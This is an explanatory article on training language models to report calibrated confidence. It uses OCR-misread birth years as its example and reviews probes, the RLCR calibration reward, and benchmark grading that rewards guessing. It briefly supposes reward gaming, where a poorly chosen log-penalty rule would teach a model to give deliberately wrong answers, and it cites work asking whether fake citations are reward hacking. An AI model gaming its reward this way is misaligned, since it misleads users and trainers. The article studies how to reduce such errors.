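Training can make a language model's stated confidence much more accurate. In a study from September 2026, training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy in ten models from 0.04 to 0.73. Such training would help with misread dates only if it used answers checked against the printed page. If the answer key came from the same bad scan the model learned from, the training would make the model more confident in the error.

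### Ten models that predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to estimate, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. The multiple-choice questions had 4 or 10 options and covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the results depended mostly on what the models could recall or calculate in one step.

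The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. Before training, they asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These estimates were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (the average correlation was 0.04).

They then fine-tuned each model together with a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusted both to reduce the squared difference between that number and the model's accuracy. On topics left out of training, the average correlation was 0.73.

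The first figure is for confidence that the models stated in words, and the second is for a number that the probe read from inside them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the probe rather than from anything the models learned. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that it is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Fitting a probe to the models before fine-tuning would show how much of the 0.73 was already there.

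The fine-tuned models also lost the ability to answer questions, so a chatbot using this method would need the original model to write the answer and the fine-tuned one to estimate how reliable that answer was.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency on others

Yax and colleagues found that the trained confidence didn't always follow accuracy. On questions unlike those in the training, it followed output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favors one option, right or wrong:

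consistency = 1 − H / log(number of options)

H is the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among the options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

Suppose a question about John Marton's birth year has four options, and a model assigns 94% probability to the misread year, 1887, and 2% to each of the others, including the correct year, 1837. Its accuracy is 0.02 and its consistency is about 0.79. If it assigned the 94% to 1837 instead, its accuracy would be 0.94, but its consistency would still be about 0.79. A confidence estimate based on consistency would therefore be the same in both cases.

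The table shows how closely the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed each measure. In each row, the model had trained on other topics within the same subject.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training had included harder multiplications and easy additions. The medical test covered topics that the training had left out, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic took the medical and academic tests, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

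On many of the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B firmly preferred a wrong answer and gave almost no probability to the correct one. Yet the confidence it had been trained to state never fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing, and was often far higher. A model that had learned 1887 from a bad scan would probably be overconfident in the same way.

To address the possible objection that the probe sat at the end of the network, where the probabilities of the options are easy to read, Yax and colleagues trained the models again with the probe halfway through. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match with accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared, but confidence still followed consistency. They conclude that a model may be unable to detect its firmly held errors internally, because a false fact in the training text can leave the same signal as a true one.

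### Adding confidence to the reward

A chatbot needs to give an answer and a confidence together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do both with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

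reward = o − (q − o)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions. A wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, and a correct answer with full confidence earns 1.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, the true probability that its answer is correct. It is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

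Some other scoring rules would fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would earn about −0.31 on average, even if the model stated its confidence as 30%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers to hard questions.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

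| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

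On unfamiliar tests, RLCR still left the model's stated confidence about 21 percentage points away from its accuracy on average, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is often too much. When they sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. For Marton, the model might give 1837 with 70% confidence on one attempt and 1887 with 80% confidence on another.

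*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar improvement from another training method, which reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model still got most questions wrong, but it now gave most of its wrong answers with low confidence.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Chatbots still sound sure of themselves even though calibration seems this easy to improve. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better than saying "I don't know", even when p is tiny. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers this way, and the other gave only partial credit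 for admitting uncertainty.

Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, published in *Nature*. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

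Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so a model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering. It would score zero by saying "I don't know".

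Kalai and colleagues tested such rules on four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, so each would have done better by never answering. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

One simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagree. In tests, this reduced wrong answers for every model but also lowered accuracy, so an ordinary leaderboard would discourage developers from using it. The method improved scores when the stated penalties for wrong answers were applied.

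Comparing two of a model's answers to the same question works well for catching guesses. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. But a model that has learned a misreading or a citation error would probably repeat it in both answers, so the comparison would not catch it.

### A reply to the grading argument

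Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that better grading can stop models from making confident false statements. They argue that a language model always has to produce another token and has no internal representation of what it doesn't know. In their view, a low probability shows only that some wording was rare in the training text, and rewards change how a model sounds but don't give it a way to tell when to decline to answer. They report that in their experiments, a separate program called a "Licensing Oracle" prevented every false answer by checking each claim against a structured database and blocking any it couldn't confirm.

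The argument goes too far, because "I don't know" is itself a series of tokens that training can make a model more likely to produce. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for this response significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The probes described above also show that a model's internal activity contains information about its accuracy.

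However, this doesn't prove that grading is the main cause of false answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the original argument lists both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but includes no experiment that separates their effects.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is stronger for errors copied from training text, because a model may have no internal sign that these are wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions such errors under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but leaves them out of its mathematics. Penalties for wrong answers discourage guessing, but a model that has learned the wrong year, 1887, isn't guessing and would answer even at a 90% confidence threshold. An outside database could catch the error if it had the right year.

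### When the answer key comes from the same scan

All of these training methods need a set of correct answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration is an exception among its examples because the model can't compute the target itself. The target has to come from an outside source of ground truth.

Suppose the page gives Marton's birth year as 1837, the OCR software read it as 1887, and the model answers 1887. The table shows the Brier penalty, (q − o)², for different levels of confidence.

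| Source of the answer key | Verdict on 1887 | Penalty at 100% confidence | Penalty at 95% | Penalty at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same scan | Correct (o = 1) | 0 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| The printed page | Wrong (o = 0) | 1 | 0.9025 | 0 |

Training pushes the model's confidence in 1887 toward 100% if the answer key comes from the scan, and toward zero if it comes from the page. The formula is the same in both cases and can't be used to determine which key is right.

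RLCR with the bad key would do further damage, because it also rewards answers that match the key. With full confidence, answering 1887 would earn 1 and answering 1837 would earn −1. Training would therefore teach a model that had learned the right year from another book to give the wrong one.

Testing wouldn't reveal the problem if the test questions came from the same text. The model's answers would match the answer key, so its high stated confidence would appear well calibrated.

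Errors in the answer key are a realistic risk when developers use software to write questions from their training documents. Piryani and colleagues avoided this in MultiOCR-QA, described earlier, by generating the questions and answers from corrected transcripts. If they had used the raw OCR text, its misreadings would have become the expected answers.

### The best confidence for an unreliable source

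A developer can't check every date, but checking a sample may be enough to estimate how often a source is wrong. If the OCR software misread 5% of the dates in a book, a date from that book has a 95% chance of being right. The average Brier penalty for stating confidence q is:

0.95(1 − q)² + 0.05q² = 0.0475 + (q − 0.95)²

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.95. Full confidence raises it by only 0.0025, so training would put very little pressure on the model to correct its overconfidence. The pressure would be stronger for a worse source, such as the poor scan in the previous section, which had about 81% of its years right. There, full confidence would raise the penalty by about 0.036, roughly 14 times as much.

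The 95% applies only if the model remembers the book correctly. If it recalls the year in the transcript 60% of the time, its answer is right about 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, of the time, ignoring lucky guesses. Training that checks the model's final answers against the page would account for both recall and transcription errors.

The model also needs a way to tell which source a date came from. Suppose half of its dates come from carefully typed records, with 1% wrong, and half from scans, with 5% wrong. If it can't distinguish them, the best it can do is state 97% confidence for every date. It would then be well calibrated overall but too confident about the scans and not confident enough about the typed records.

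Even perfect calibration wouldn't identify the wrong dates. If 50 of the 1,000 dates in a book were misread, the model would give 95% confidence to every date, including the misread ones. A user who sees "1887 (95% sure)" will probably accept the year. Calibrated confidence is more useful for deciding which sources to check again than for catching a particular error.

### What the training would need

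No published experiment appears to have trained a model to state how sure it is of facts it learned from OCR text. Such an experiment would need two things that ordinary confidence training doesn't provide.

To get checked answers for training, people would have to compare a sample of dates with the page images. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate a source's 5% error rate to within about two percentage points, but not to train a model. RLCR used 20,000 questions, and the smallest training set in the study by Yax and colleagues had about 10,000. At one minute per date, checking 10,000 would take about 167 hours.

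The sample has to be random. Checking only dates that differ between two scans would find errors quickly, but it would exaggerate how common they are. Checking only passages that software has marked as damaged would miss misreadings that look normal. The OCRerrcr program from Langlais and colleagues could therefore help a developer choose which sources to sample, but it couldn't replace checking a random sample.

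The model's internal activity needs to contain some clue to where a fact came from. Source labels might provide one, but in the earlier experiment with random tags, a classifier couldn't recover a tag placed at the start of a statement.

The question alone may be enough to indicate what kind of source the model learned the answer from. It probably learned about a minor Victorian engraver from a scanned book and about a living politician from the web. The arithmetic results suggest that a model can learn how accurate it is on a narrow type of question. If its training included thousands of checked questions about obscure Victorians, it might learn to state about 80% confidence in its answers about all such people, without any label. This would work only for subjects similar to those in the checked questions, so those questions would have to cover many kinds of books. The test questions should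 come from other books, to check that the model hasn't just memorized the answers.

It would be easier to start with a retrieval system, because the source document for each answer is known. Using MultiOCR-QA, a developer could show the model the raw OCR passage, grade its answer against the corrected text, and train it with RLCR. The model might learn to lower its confidence when a passage is visibly damaged. If a passage looks clean but contains a misread year, the model could learn only the average error rate for clean-looking passages.

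Uncertainty about a reading is easiest to measure while the software is processing the page image. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained probes to detect when a vision-language model was likely to misread text in an image, such as taking "50 mph" for "60 mph". The most useful signals came from the model's middle layers rather than its last ones, and the probes also worked on other datasets. An OCR system with such a probe could write the estimated risk of error next to each doubtful digit, so that a transcript used to train a language model would at least show which digits were uncertain.
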